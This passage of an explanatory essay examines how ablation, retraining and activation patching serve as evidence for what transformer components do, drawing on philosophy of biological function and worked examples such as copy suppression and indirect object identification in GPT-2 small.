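# Ablation, counterfactual intervention and variant models as evidence for what neural network components do

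## What a component is, and what it can mean to say what it is for

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, the weights, are set by training rather than by a designer. Researchers who want to know what one part of a network does usually compare the network with an altered version. They disable the part, give it the activity it had on another input, or train a second network without it. Lesion studies in neuroscience and gene knockouts in biology are older methods of the same kind. This work on neural networks is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal computations explain its behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, identify four uses of that name, the narrowest of which requires a causal claim, and intervening on the network can support such a claim.

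Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about the functional role of each part, and testing those hypotheses. Most of the testing compares the network with altered versions of it. Quite different comparisons all produce the same kind of number, an increase in the network's error, so it is easy to cite that number as evidence for a claim it has no bearing on.

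### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, describe the residual stream as a set of parallel streams, one at each token position, running from the bottom of the network to the top. The parts of the network read from it, compute something, and add their results back in.

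Two kinds of part do most of the work. An attention head moves information between positions: standing at one token, it scores that token and every earlier one, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds to the stream a correspondingly weighted average of vectors derived from those positions. An MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies again to get back a vector of the stream's size. The numbers in the middle are the block's neurons. Before a head or an MLP block reads the stream, a normalisation layer rescales the vector to a standard size. Leaving that rescaling out of the notation, one layer of the usual design with heads h₁ to hₙ and MLP block m does this to the stream x:

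x′ = x + h₁(x) + … + hₙ(x)

x″ = x′ + m(x′)

After the last layer, the network multiplies the stream by one more matrix to get a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and scaling the results to sum to one gives the network's probabilities for the next token.

Activations are the intermediate values that a network computes on a particular input. They change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same. An ablation replaces a component's output with a value that carries less information about the current input, or none. This changes activations but not weights, whereas further training changes the weights.

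Each head and MLP block only adds to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the original token vector and all their outputs. Removing one of these parts deletes its term from the sum and also changes the output of every later part, because later parts take the altered stream as input.

Researchers usually measure how well the network predicts text by its loss, where lower is better. The loss for a single prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next, and researchers average it over a large body of text. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3.00 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the right token, and a loss of 3.40 corresponds to about 3.3%.

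Training begins with random weights and lowers the loss by gradient descent. At each step the network makes predictions on a batch of text, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out, for every weight w at once, how the loss L would change if that weight rose by a tiny amount. Every weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is a small step size. This happens many thousands of times. At no point does anybody assign a job to a particular head. Developers only need to design the training process, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that come out of it. The jobs, if there are any, have to be found afterwards.

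### What counts as a component

From here on, a component is any part of a network that we can single out and intervene on: an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron, a normalisation layer, or a direction in activation space (a pattern across many neurons or many entries of the residual stream, whose strength varies with the input). This definition is deliberately broad, and a component need not have exactly one job.

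A network's architectural parts often don't match its functional parts. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and that whole layers are too coarse to count as functional units. One explanation is superposition. A "feature" here is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents internally. Millière and Buckner cite the finding that networks can represent many more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions, which causes some interference between them.

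That rough definition has been hard to make precise. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the paper behind the finding, Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Oddly, whether a direction in an actual network counts as a feature would then depend on how a larger network, which may never be trained, would use its neurons. The definition therefore involves a comparison with another network even before we ask what the feature does.

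Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is a single true way to divide a network into components. They point to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few directions from a long list. Depending on the settings the experimenter picks, a sparse autoencoder splits the same activations into fewer, broader features or more, finer ones, and the method provides no way to tell which list is right. Many researchers treat this as a defect to fix, but Williams and colleagues reply that biologists work with organs, cells and molecules without supposing that one of these levels is the real one. They argue that a decomposition should be judged by how well it supports understanding, prediction and control for the purpose at hand.

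I find it hard to see

 how anyone could settle that dispute in general, but the comparisons described below do not depend on settling it. They need only a part that somebody has picked out and can alter. What does follow is that a statement about what a part does is a statement about that part under that way of cutting, and a different cut may give a better account of the same behaviour.

### Relevance, role and contribution

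Suppose a researcher has picked out a head and says that it "matters" for some behaviour. The sentence could carry any of three claims.

Saying that a head is for a behaviour could mean that the head is causally relevant to it, so that changing the head changes the behaviour. This idea comes from the interventionist account of causation, which Millière and Buckner summarise. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while everything else stays fixed. Ordinary ablation lets later components respond, so it also picks up indirect effects. Either way, in a network where almost everything feeds into almost everything downstream, some change to almost any component will alter some output a little. A claim of causal relevance is therefore interesting only if it includes the size of the effect and the inputs on which it occurs.

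Saying what an attention head is for could mean describing its role, the operation it performs in the network's computation on a stated set of inputs. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. Given "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" finds the first and raises the probability of "sat".

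It could also mean that the head helped the network learn better or faster during training. A component's contribution to training can be very different from its role. Normalisation layers, for example, rescale vectors in the finished network, but engineers include them in large part because they make training more stable.

Researchers most often move too quickly when they infer a component's role from its causal relevance. Richard Gregory, a British psychologist of perception, warned against this inference before the field existed, in his 1961 chapter "The Brain as an Engineering Problem", and repeated the warning in an interview for Web of Stories. Removing a resistor from a radio may make the radio howl, but this does not show that the resistor was a howl suppressor. Gregory was criticizing neurologists who see a symptom after damage to a brain region and conclude that the region had been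 preventing the symptom. The rest of the circuit produces the howl when the resistor is gone. In the working radio, the resistor may only have held a voltage at the level an amplifier needed.

Researchers can make the same mistake with language models by labelling a head a "repetition suppressor" because the model repeats one word endlessly after the head is ablated. The head may instead have carried information about the topic, and without that information the later layers may have defaulted to the last token.

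Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the distinction between causal relevance and causal role one of their principles for the field. They argue that ablating, patching or steering a component can show that changing it affects the behaviour, but that the same effect may fit several accounts of what the component does. They propose writing down the operation the component supposedly performs and deriving predictions from it about where and when an effect should appear, which downstream quantities should change and in which direction, and which should stay roughly the same.

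If ablating a head raises the loss on repeated text, the head might be an induction head, or it might only signal that the text is repeating while another head does the copying. Ablation would raise the loss in either case, so the size of the effect can't distinguish the two accounts. But they predict different results if we change "sat" to "slept" in the first sentence about the cat. An induction head should switch to promoting "slept", whereas a head that only signals repetition should output much the same vector as before.

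### Three networks "without" the component

"The model without this component" can refer to three different networks. The first has exactly the same weights, but with one output replaced by zero, an average, or something else, and the choice of replacement has consequences of its own. The second is that same network after further training has adjusted its remaining weights to the gap. The third is a network trained from the start without the component.

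A network trained with one head fewer is also a smaller network, and smaller networks usually do somewhat worse whatever they lack. The researcher can use the saved weights elsewhere, such as in a wider MLP block, but then the comparison is between a head and a slightly larger MLP. Or the researcher can keep the head but suppress its output throughout training, leaving its weights unused. Each of these three comparisons tests something slightly different, and none is the correct control, so a report of the result needs to say which one the researcher made.

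Neuroscientists have found that the effects of losing a brain region can differ between a sudden loss and a long-standing one. Hu and colleagues describe work on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a region involved in song disrupts singing at once, while permanently destroying it causes deficits that fade. They take this to show that sudden silencing throws downstream circuits off balance, so the immediate deficit is a poor guide to what the region itself does. A researcher who saw only the silencing experiment would have called the region indispensable, while one who tested the birds long after the lesion might have called it irrelevant.

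It helps to have separate names for the three differences. The names below are labels adopted here for convenience, not established terms.

- The *removal effect* is the loss of the trained network with the component ablated, minus the loss of the intact network, with all other weights unchanged.
- The *removal effect after retraining* is the same difference, measured after the remaining weights have been trained further.
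- The *training effect* is the loss of a network trained without the component, or with it suppressed, minus the loss of a network trained normally.

Here is a worked example. The losses are invented and come from no experiment.

| Network | Loss (invented) | Difference from intact | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.00 | – | – |
| Same weights, component ablated | 3.40 | 0.40 | removal effect |
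| Ablated, remaining weights trained further | 3.02 | 0.02 | removal effect after retraining |
| Trained without the component | 3.30 | 0.30 | training effect |

The removal effect of 0.40 supports the claim that the finished network, at its present weights and on this body of text, causally depends on the component's output, and it measures the size of that dependence. For the reason Gregory gave, it doesn't show what operation the component performs. The effect is also an average, which could come from a rise of 0.40 on every token or from a rise of 4.0 on one token in ten and none on the others. Those two patterns would suggest very different roles for the component.

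The remaining gap of 0.02 shows that the other weights can make up for nearly all of the damage, given this much further training. It does not show that the component had been doing little, because removing it did 0.40 of damage before that training. The network also need not have held a spare copy of the mechanism all along, since the further training may have built a new one. Finally, the 0.02 is measured against an intact network that had no extra training. If that network would have reached 2.95 with the same extra training, the gap between equally trained networks is 0.07.

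The training effect of 0.30 supports the claim that the network trained with the component ended up better than the one trained without it. It doesn't show whether the component does anything in the finished network, or what it does. The network without the component may have been learning more slowly, if both runs stopped at the same step. It may also have done worse because it was smaller, if nothing replaced the missing weights. Two runs that differ only in their random starting weights also end at slightly different losses, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence for a small difference.

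The network did almost as well without the component when it was retrained after the removal (0.02), but not when it was trained without the component from the start (0.30). The component may have helped the rest of the network reach a good arrangement of weights, which needed only a little adjustment after the component was removed. Alternatively, the retrained network may have done better simply because it had more training in total. The four losses are consistent with both explanations, but training the network without the component for longer would help distinguish them.

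Other combinations are possible. If the network trained without the component had reached 3.01, the removal effect would still be 0.40. The finished network would depend heavily on the component, even though training could have found a substitute for it. A component with a removal effect of zero might still have a large training effect if it helped early in training and then fell out of use.

### Two accounts of function

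People who ask what a component is "for" are usually asking about its function, and philosophers of biology have argued for half a century about what it means for something to have a function. Two kinds of answer matter here because they require different evidence.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, ties function to a style of explanation in which a system's complicated capacity is explained by the simpler capacities of its parts and the way they are organised. An assembly line, his plainest example, can produce the product because each worker or machine can do its own task and the tasks happen in a certain order. The function of the worker at a given point is whatever we cite that worker as doing when we explain the line's capacity. In general, a part x of a system s has the function of doing φ, relative to an analysis of how s is able to do ψ, if x can do φ in s and the analysis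 adequately explains the ability to ψ partly by citing that fact.

This definition is close to what interpretability researchers mean by a role. If s is a language model, ψ is continuing repeated text, and φ is finding the earlier occurrence and promoting what followed it, the definition gives the usual claim about an induction head. It also makes explicit that the claim is relative to a capacity. Cummins notes that when an assembly line makes several products, a worker's skill may be his function with respect to one product and irrelevant to another. Likewise, a head can have one role on repeated text and a different role, or none, on arithmetic.

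Cummins also argues that a part can have a function without being necessary. The function of the left kidney is to remove waste from the blood, yet a person with a healthy right kidney could do without it. Defining function by necessity would absurdly imply that neither kidney has one. Similarly, if ablating a network component has an effect near zero, that does not refute its claimed role, because another component may do the same job or be able to take it over.

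An obvious objection to Cummins's account is that it assigns functions too freely. The heart's throbbing adds to the total noise of the circulatory system, so the account seems to make noise-making a function of the heart. Cummins answers that an analysis is more valuable when the parts' capacities are simpler than the capacity they explain and different in kind from it, and when the organisation linking the parts is more complex. The analysis of circulatory noise does badly on all three criteria, and so do many loose claims about networks. "This MLP block helps to predict the next token" explains the prediction of tokens by a part's help in predicting tokens. "This head copies the token that followed the last occurrence" is better, because copying is much simpler than predicting text.

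Cummins denies that a part's function explains why the part is there, at least in things people didn't make. He imagines a stone fragment that fell into a ruined building and that local people have used as a sundial for centuries. Its function is to tell the time, but that doesn't explain why it is there.

The rival family of accounts starts from Larry Wright's proposal in "Functions" (1973) that, roughly, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Hearts exist because they pump blood, not because they make a sound. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, judged that much of the later literature had in effect been refining Wright's idea. In the refined version, called the selected-effects account, a trait's function is the effect for which past selection favoured it. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, gives the example of zebra stripes,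 which on one biological hypothesis exist because they deterred biting flies. If the hypothesis is right, the stripes have the function of deterring flies but not of entertaining people on safari.

Defining function by history is attractive because history can separate functions from lucky accidents and make sense of malfunction. A broken arm keeps its function even though it cannot perform it. Cummins's definition requires the part to be capable of the operation, and critics have often said that this leaves no room for things that fail at their function. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* disputes that objection and argues that the two approaches may be easier to unify than their defenders suppose.

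### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Training does not literally select components for their effect on the loss, so the selected-effects account does not apply to networks as it does to zebras. Natural selection needs a population of variants, some of which leave more copies than others. Gradient descent in its ordinary form has one network, and it calculates which way to adjust each weight rather than trying many slightly different heads and keeping the best. Buller describes a weaker version of the theory, which drops the demand for selection and asks only that a trait be a reproduction of earlier items with the same effect. Networks don't meet this condition either, because a head at step 50,000 is the same head as before with different weights, not a copy of a parent head.

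Garson argues that a trait need not reproduce to acquire a function. It can acquire one by differential retention, which means that it did something that made it persist better than some alternative within a population. His main example is the brain, where synapses do not reproduce, but some persist in place of others during development and learning. He thinks it would be bizarre to accept that trial-and-error learning can create new functions but deny that the selection of synapses can.

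Garson's examples come from biology, so extending the account to trained networks requires a further argument. The argument is that a network with random starting weights contains many faint, partial versions of possible computations, and gradient descent strengthens the ones that lower the loss. Many training recipes also include weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero, so computations that don't help lower the loss tend to fade. The computations that remain after training have, in a fair sense, persisted because of what they did.

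One objection to treating training as differential retention is that the population is hard to define. Synapses can be counted, and a lost synapse is gone, but a partial computation in a network has no clear edges, may share its weights with a dozen others, and changes so much during training that "retained" may be the wrong word. Gradient descent seems to build computations as much as it keeps them. One might then prefer the accounts, which Garson mentions and rejects, on which any suitable feedback loop can create functions, with or without selection. Gradient descent fits these quite well, since a component's effect on the loss at one step determines how its weights change at the next. Whether training gives components functions therefore depends on the theory of function. Training is not selection among copies, but it is arguably differential retention, and it is clearly a feedback process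 in which components' effects help explain what the network later contains.

The architecture has a separate history. Engineers chose to include attention heads and normalisation layers, and they kept these designs because networks with them did well. Like a sundial maker's reasons, the engineers' reasons explain why a part exists. They can explain why layer 12 has a head 7, but not why that head came to copy tokens.

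A selected-effects claim about a component is therefore a claim about how training went, but the training effect doesn't show whether it is true. Suppose that a head's copying lowered the loss throughout training and that this is why its weights grew as they did. Copying is then the head's function on a historical account. A network trained without that head might still reach the same loss because another head learned to copy instead, in which case the training effect would be zero. Cummins made the corresponding point about hearts, that citing what a thing does doesn't explain why it is there rather than some equivalent. To support the historical claim, a researcher needs saved copies of the network from many points in training to show that the operation was already lowering the loss while the weights behind it were growing.

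## Removing a component from a trained model

Of the three differences, the removal effect takes the least compute to measure because it requires no training. A researcher picks a component, a set of inputs and a metric such as the loss, then runs the network normally to get a baseline score. The researcher runs the same inputs again, but replaces the component's output with another value as soon as the network computes it. The later parts of the network run as usual on the inputs they now receive. The researcher then compares the two scores.

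Write A(x) for the component's normal output on input x, and M(x, a) for the network's prediction on x when we force that output to be a. The intact network computes M(x, A(x)). If r is the replacement value, y is the right answer and E is an average over the inputs, then

removal effect = E[loss(M(x, r), y)] − E[loss(M(x, A(x)), y)]

The awkward part is r. A network has no setting for "no output here". Later layers will do arithmetic on whatever vector arrives, and a vector of zeros is as much a value as any other. Researchers mostly use one of these:

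- *Zero ablation*: r = 0.
- *Mean ablation*: r = μ = E[A(X′)], the component's average output over some reference set of inputs.
- *Resample ablation*: r = A(X′), the component's output on another input X′, drawn at random and independently of x.
- *Optimal ablation*: r = a*, the single constant that does the least damage, or a* = argmin over a of E[loss(M(x, a), y)].

A component's output A(x) is the sum of its average, μ, and a part that varies with the input, δ(x). *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to point out that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). Resample ablation keeps μ but replaces δ(x) with the δ of an unrelated input, so the component's outputs keep their usual spread but no longer match the text. Optimal ablation also removes δ(x), and it replaces μ with whatever constant works best.

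Attention heads and MLP blocks only add to the residual stream, so setting one's output to zero is the same as deleting it. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* that setting the output to its mean is the same as replacing the component with a fixed vector.

An ablation can target the wrong numbers, whatever value replaces them. An attention layer computes its heads separately, then multiplies their outputs by a matrix that mixes them. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares zeroing a head's numbers before that matrix with zeroing the same positions after it, an easy mistake to make. Zeroing after the mixing removes part of every head's output. On a copying task, the two versions gave almost unrelated scores for 144 heads (a correlation of 0.057),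 and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

Researchers also choose whether to let later heads change where they attend. Ordinary ablation allows this. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes pattern-preserving ablation, in which the researcher records all the attention weights from a run of the intact network and reuses them in the ablated run. The ablation can then change the content that heads move, but not the positions they move it from. The two methods gave similar results in that study, but they may not in others.

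### A worked example

Suppose a component outputs 10 + s, where s is +1 or −1 equally often. The next step subtracts 10 to predict s, and the loss is the squared error. The intact network always predicts s correctly, so its loss is 0.

With zero ablation, the next step receives 0 and predicts −10. The error is 11 when s is +1 and 9 when s is −1, so the average loss is (121 + 81)/2 = 101. With mean ablation, the next step receives 10 and predicts 0, which is off by 1 every time, for a loss of 1. With resample ablation, it receives 9 or 11 at random. The prediction is right half the time and otherwise off by 2, for a loss of 4, so the average loss is 2. The best constant here is the mean, so optimal ablation also gives a loss of 1.

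In fact any constant c gives an average loss of

1 + (c − 10)²

The 1 is the loss from removing the information about s, and it remains whichever constant is used. The second term is the loss from giving the next step a number far from those it was built to handle, which is unrelated to s. It accounts for 100 of the 101 points of loss under zero ablation, so treating the 101 as a measure of how much information the component carried would overstate that amount by a factor of about a hundred.

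Resample ablation causes a different problem. Both 9 and 11 are ordinary values, but half of the time the resampled value is wrong for the current input, and the next step uses it as though it were right. This false information causes the extra point of loss. An unfamiliar value is also not necessarily harmful, since the intact component never outputs 10, yet 10 does the least damage.

Suppose a second component outputs s alone, and the next step uses that output directly. This component carries the same information as the first, but zero ablation gives a loss of 1 instead of 101. If both components were in one network, a ranking by zero ablation would put the first far above the second only because of the first component's offset.

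A constant other than the mean sometimes gives a lower loss. Suppose s is +3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, and the loss is the absolute error. The component's average output is still 10, so the prediction under mean ablation is 0. The loss is then 3 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, which averages 1.5. Replacing the output with 9 makes the prediction −1 every time, so the loss is 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 1.0.

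| Replacement | s = ±1, squared loss | s = +3 or −1, absolute loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 101 | 10 |
| Mean | 1 | 1.5 |
| Resample | 2 | 1.5 |
| Optimal | 1 | 1.0 |

### The best constant

Li and Janson (2024) built a method on this distinction in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They use "deletion" for the loss of information about the input and "spoofing" for the other kind of damage, in which the replacement value carries false information into later layers. Spoofing can make the network treat one input as if it were another, as resampling does in the example. It can also give later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

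To measure the effect of deletion alone, they define a component's importance by the best performance the network could have reached without it. They call an ablation "total" if the replacement is statistically independent of the input, which covers all four kinds above. They argue that the right total ablation is the one that does the least damage. Every total ablation removes all of the component's information about the input, so missing information can't explain any extra damage the others do.

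They also measure the damage differently from the formula above. Instead of comparing the ablated network with the right answers, they compare it with the intact network's own predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The intact network then scores exactly 0, and no ablation can score below that. (In the worked example the intact network is always right, so the two ways of measuring agree.)

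One of the paper's examples shows how large the effect of spoofing can be on this scale. A classifier has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is removed, a sensible output is 50% for each label, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label, and the loss is infinite.

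The proof that optimal ablation gives the smallest gap is short. Let g(a) be the average loss over all inputs when the component always outputs the constant a. A total ablation draws its replacement value without regard to the input, so its average loss is an average of g over the values it draws. An average can't be lower than the smallest thing averaged, and the smallest value of g is g(a*), by definition. Subtracting the intact loss from both sides gives

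Δ_optimal ≤ Δ_any total ablation

In the worked example, resampling draws 9 or 11. Either value, used as a constant, gives a loss of 2, so the average loss from resampling is also 2. The constant 10 gives a lower loss of 1.

In a real network, nobody can solve directly for the best constant, a*. Li and Janson approximate it by starting from the mean and adjusting that value by gradient descent.

Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. They used indirect object identification, a common test case in this field, with prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". Averaged over the 156 components, the gap was 0.0584 with zero ablation, 0.0559 with resampling, 0.0405 with the mean and 0.0035 with the optimised constant. For the median component,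 the gap with the optimised constant was 11% of the zero-ablation gap, 18% of the resampling gap and 33% of the mean-ablation gap. By their definitions, most of the gap measured with the older methods on this task is spoofing.

They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from a more careful procedure, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on a matching prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. This is encouraging, but the matched-prompt ranking isn't necessarily correct. Li and Janson think the matched-prompt method suffers from spoofing, since it removes less information than optimal ablation but raises the loss more.

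The choice of ablation method also affected how Li and Janson judged circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that supposedly produce a behaviour. Other researchers had worked out a circuit for this task by hand. When Li and Janson ablated everything outside the circuit by the older methods, a search algorithm could find smaller circuits with gaps 84 to 85% lower, which makes the hand-made circuit look poor. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better.

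A serious objection, which Li and Janson partly raise themselves, is that an optimised constant may activate mechanisms the network wasn't using for the task, particularly if several routes lead to the same answer. The gap would then understate what the component was doing. They reply that a network is unlikely to hold many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, since the redundancy would waste capacity. That reply looks weak for this particular task, because some later heads in GPT-2 small are known to compensate when the heads that copy the name stop working.

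As the worked example shows, replacing a component's output with a constant can also understate what the component contributes. When s is usually −1, the best constant is the one that predicts −1, so the ablated network keeps the correct default answer even though the component supplied that default in the intact network. In the extreme case, a component outputs 10 on every input and the next step relies on that value. Mean and optimal ablation give this component a score of exactly zero, while zero ablation shows that the network fails without it.

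The claim being tested therefore determines whether the extra damage under zero ablation is an artefact. If the claim is that the component carries information about the particular input, the extra damage is an artefact and optimal ablation is the better measure. But if the claim is that the network would break without the component, the constant part of the component's output counts too.

### How far conclusions change with the replacement value

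Researchers still disagree about which replacement value should be the default. García-Carrasco and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal to make zero ablation the gold standard for interpretability, but the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that zero ablation often gives noisy results, because zeros can cause disruptions that never occur when the model runs normally. Studies that ran the same experiment with more than one value provide more useful evidence.

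Some conclusions hold when the ablation method changes. *Beyond Importance* (2026) split GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and tested each on factual recall, using 500 matched pairs of prompts. The first MLP block ranked first under zero ablation, mean ablation and a swap of activations between the paired prompts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five models and measured the effect of zeroing those circuits. They repeated the experiments with mean ablation and report that their conclusions still hold.

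The exact membership of a circuit is less certain. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the choice between zero, mean and resample ablation made a material difference, and notes that this choice may change which circuit a search finds for the same model and task. However, different circuits need not mean different mechanisms. The researchers extracted circuits for copying rare and common tokens from the Pythia language models and found that they differed in structure. But connections found only for one range of token frequency generally helped on the other ranges too, and there was no reliable evidence that the computations differed.

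Mean ablation can also fail to distinguish between components. In *Thinking Sparks!*, the mean-ablation variants that were practical to run often showed little difference between groups of heads, so the study used zero ablation and treated a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal. Zero ablation is reasonable for a claim this narrow. A large effect doesn't establish that the heads carry a lot of task information, since the damage might come from removing their average output.

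*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to low-resource languages, tests sets of heads by keeping one set and ablating all the others. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, one comparison set retained 69.9% of the full model's accuracy when all other heads were zeroed. Yet zeroing that same set and leaving the other heads intact reduced accuracy by only 5.6%. According to the paper, high accuracy when only one set is kept can reflect redundancy or the removal of heads that had been interfering. The paper's main results use mean ablation, with zero ablation only as a check.

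This is only a guess from a handful of studies, but when the replacement value changes, a finding that one component clearly matters most seems more likely to hold than a comparison between groups of heads or the exact list of components in a circuit.

### The choice of inputs

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the choices that ablation studies often leave implicit: the replacement value, the metric, and the set of inputs that supplies the reference activations. The reference inputs are easy to overlook. For example, a head's mean output over prompts that all end with somebody giving something to somebody still contains everything the prompts have in common, including any signal that a name should come next. Replacing the head's output with a mean over ordinary web text removes that signal too, and the measured effect may well be larger.

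Even differences in prompt length can leak information. Li and Janson calculated a separate mean activation for each prompt position. Only the longest prompt reached the last position, so the mean there would have been that prompt's own activation. They therefore pooled the late positions.

The inputs used for scoring matter even more, and the best-known example is an attention head in GPT-2 small. On the indirect-object task, a few heads consistently lower the score of the name that should come next. Ablating one of them makes the model assign a higher probability to the correct name, so the head is harmful if judged on this task alone.

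In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10), on OpenWebText, an open copy of the kind of text GPT-2 was trained on. The head lowers the loss on this text. In "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier parts of the network tend to predict a word that has already appeared, "love". The head attends back to "love" and writes a vector into the stream that lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war". They call this copy suppression.

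On the indirect-object task, earlier heads copy "John" from the prompt, and L10H7 again suppresses the copy, though not enough to change the model's top prediction. The task's design makes the copied word the right answer every time, so a researcher who saw only this task would probably describe L10H7 as a head that opposes correct names.

To check how much of the head's work fits their description, McDougall and colleagues ablated L10H7 on OpenWebText, with its mean as the replacement, and looked at the 5% of completions where it had most effect. These accounted for half of the head's total benefit, and 80% of the ones they sampled were copy suppression. They then ablated everything the head does except copy suppression. If D_full is the average KL divergence from the intact model after mean-ablating the head's direct effect on the output, and D_partial is the divergence when copy suppression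 stays, the share explained is

1 − D_partial / D_full = 76.9%

This is unusually strong support for a role across a whole training distribution, though it leaves almost a quarter of the effect unexplained. The paper also reports that GPT-2 small is somewhat overconfident in its predictions, and that removing the head's direct effect makes it underconfident. The paper does not conclude that the head formed to correct overconfidence. The head may have formed to suppress naive copying, with better calibration as a side effect, and ablating it after training can't show which explanation is right.

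A researcher can tell that a component harms performance on a task only by comparing the network's predictions with the right answers. Li and Janson's measure compares the ablated network with the intact one, so any change in the predictions counts as damage. Under that measure, L10H7 would look important on the indirect-object task instead of harmful.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) studies a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks. It estimates how much the loss typically rises when one head's weights change slightly. The model's two induction heads scored almost identically on general training text, but one scored significantly higher than the other on computer code. The researchers also ablated each head and examined the tokens whose predictions worsened most. For the head that scored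 higher on code, these tokens featured more punctuation and special characters.

Testing on one task can also lead to the opposite error, where a general-purpose component looks specialized. Li and Subramani ablated each task's circuit and measured accuracy on that task and on the other five. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did on average. With a second way of finding the circuits, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits shared most of their components, chiefly MLP blocks. An experiment on addition alone would have shown that accuracy on addition collapses without its circuit, but not that accuracy on other tasks collapses too.

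### Removing a direction instead of a part

Removing a whole attention head is an imprecise way to test a hypothesis about one signal, because the head can write many other signals into the residual stream and many other heads can write the same one. Directional ablation removes the residual stream vector's component along the signal's direction and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

Let v be a vector of length 1 that points along the direction of interest, and let a be an activation. The dot product v·a measures how strongly a points along v, and subtracting that amount gives

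a′ = a − (v·a)v

The result, a′, is perpendicular to v, so any component that reads only along v gets zero. If a = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then a′ = (0, 4).

This formula sets the signal to zero, which invites the trouble we saw with zero ablation. A version that sets it to its average instead is

a′ = μ + P(a − μ), with P = I − vvᵀ

where μ is the mean activation, I is the identity matrix and P is the projection that deletes the part along v. If μ = (2, 1) in the same example, then a′ = (2, 4). The first entry has its usual value, and the second is untouched. Li and Janson use this version on the residual stream. They also describe the reverse test, for the hypothesis that everything relevant in a component lies in a certain subspace: keep the component's output within that subspace, and replace everything outside it with an optimised constant.

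Removing an attention head deletes everything that head writes, but other components may still write the same signal. Removing the head may therefore have little effect even when the signal is essential. Removing a direction from the residual stream deletes one signal, whichever components wrote it, and leaves the rest of their output intact. A later layer can write the signal back, so projecting the direction out at a single layer doesn't guarantee that the signal stays out.

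Directional ablation also depends on choosing the right direction. For "the next word is John", the obvious choice is the direction the model uses to turn the final residual stream into a logit for "John". McDougall and colleagues used this direction to study the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which start promoting the right name when the usual name-copying heads stop. If the backup heads worked by reading this direction, removing it from the signal they receive should change what they do, but for most of them it changed little. These heads must respond largely to other directions, which ablating the name-copying heads whole could not have revealed.

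## Swapping activations between two inputs

Activation patching is another way to test one signal in a component that carries several. It replaces the component's activation with the one from a second prompt, so the component's output changes only where the two prompts make it differ. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome". Patching in activations from an Italian version would show where the model represents the language, and patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" would show which parts process the landmark.

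### One pair of sentences

In the indirect-object task, a model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the correct name, here "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

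For the second prompt, we change one word: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Now the right answer is "John". Researchers call the original prompt clean and the altered one corrupted, although both are perfectly good English. Patching one head then takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt and the researcher saves the head's output.
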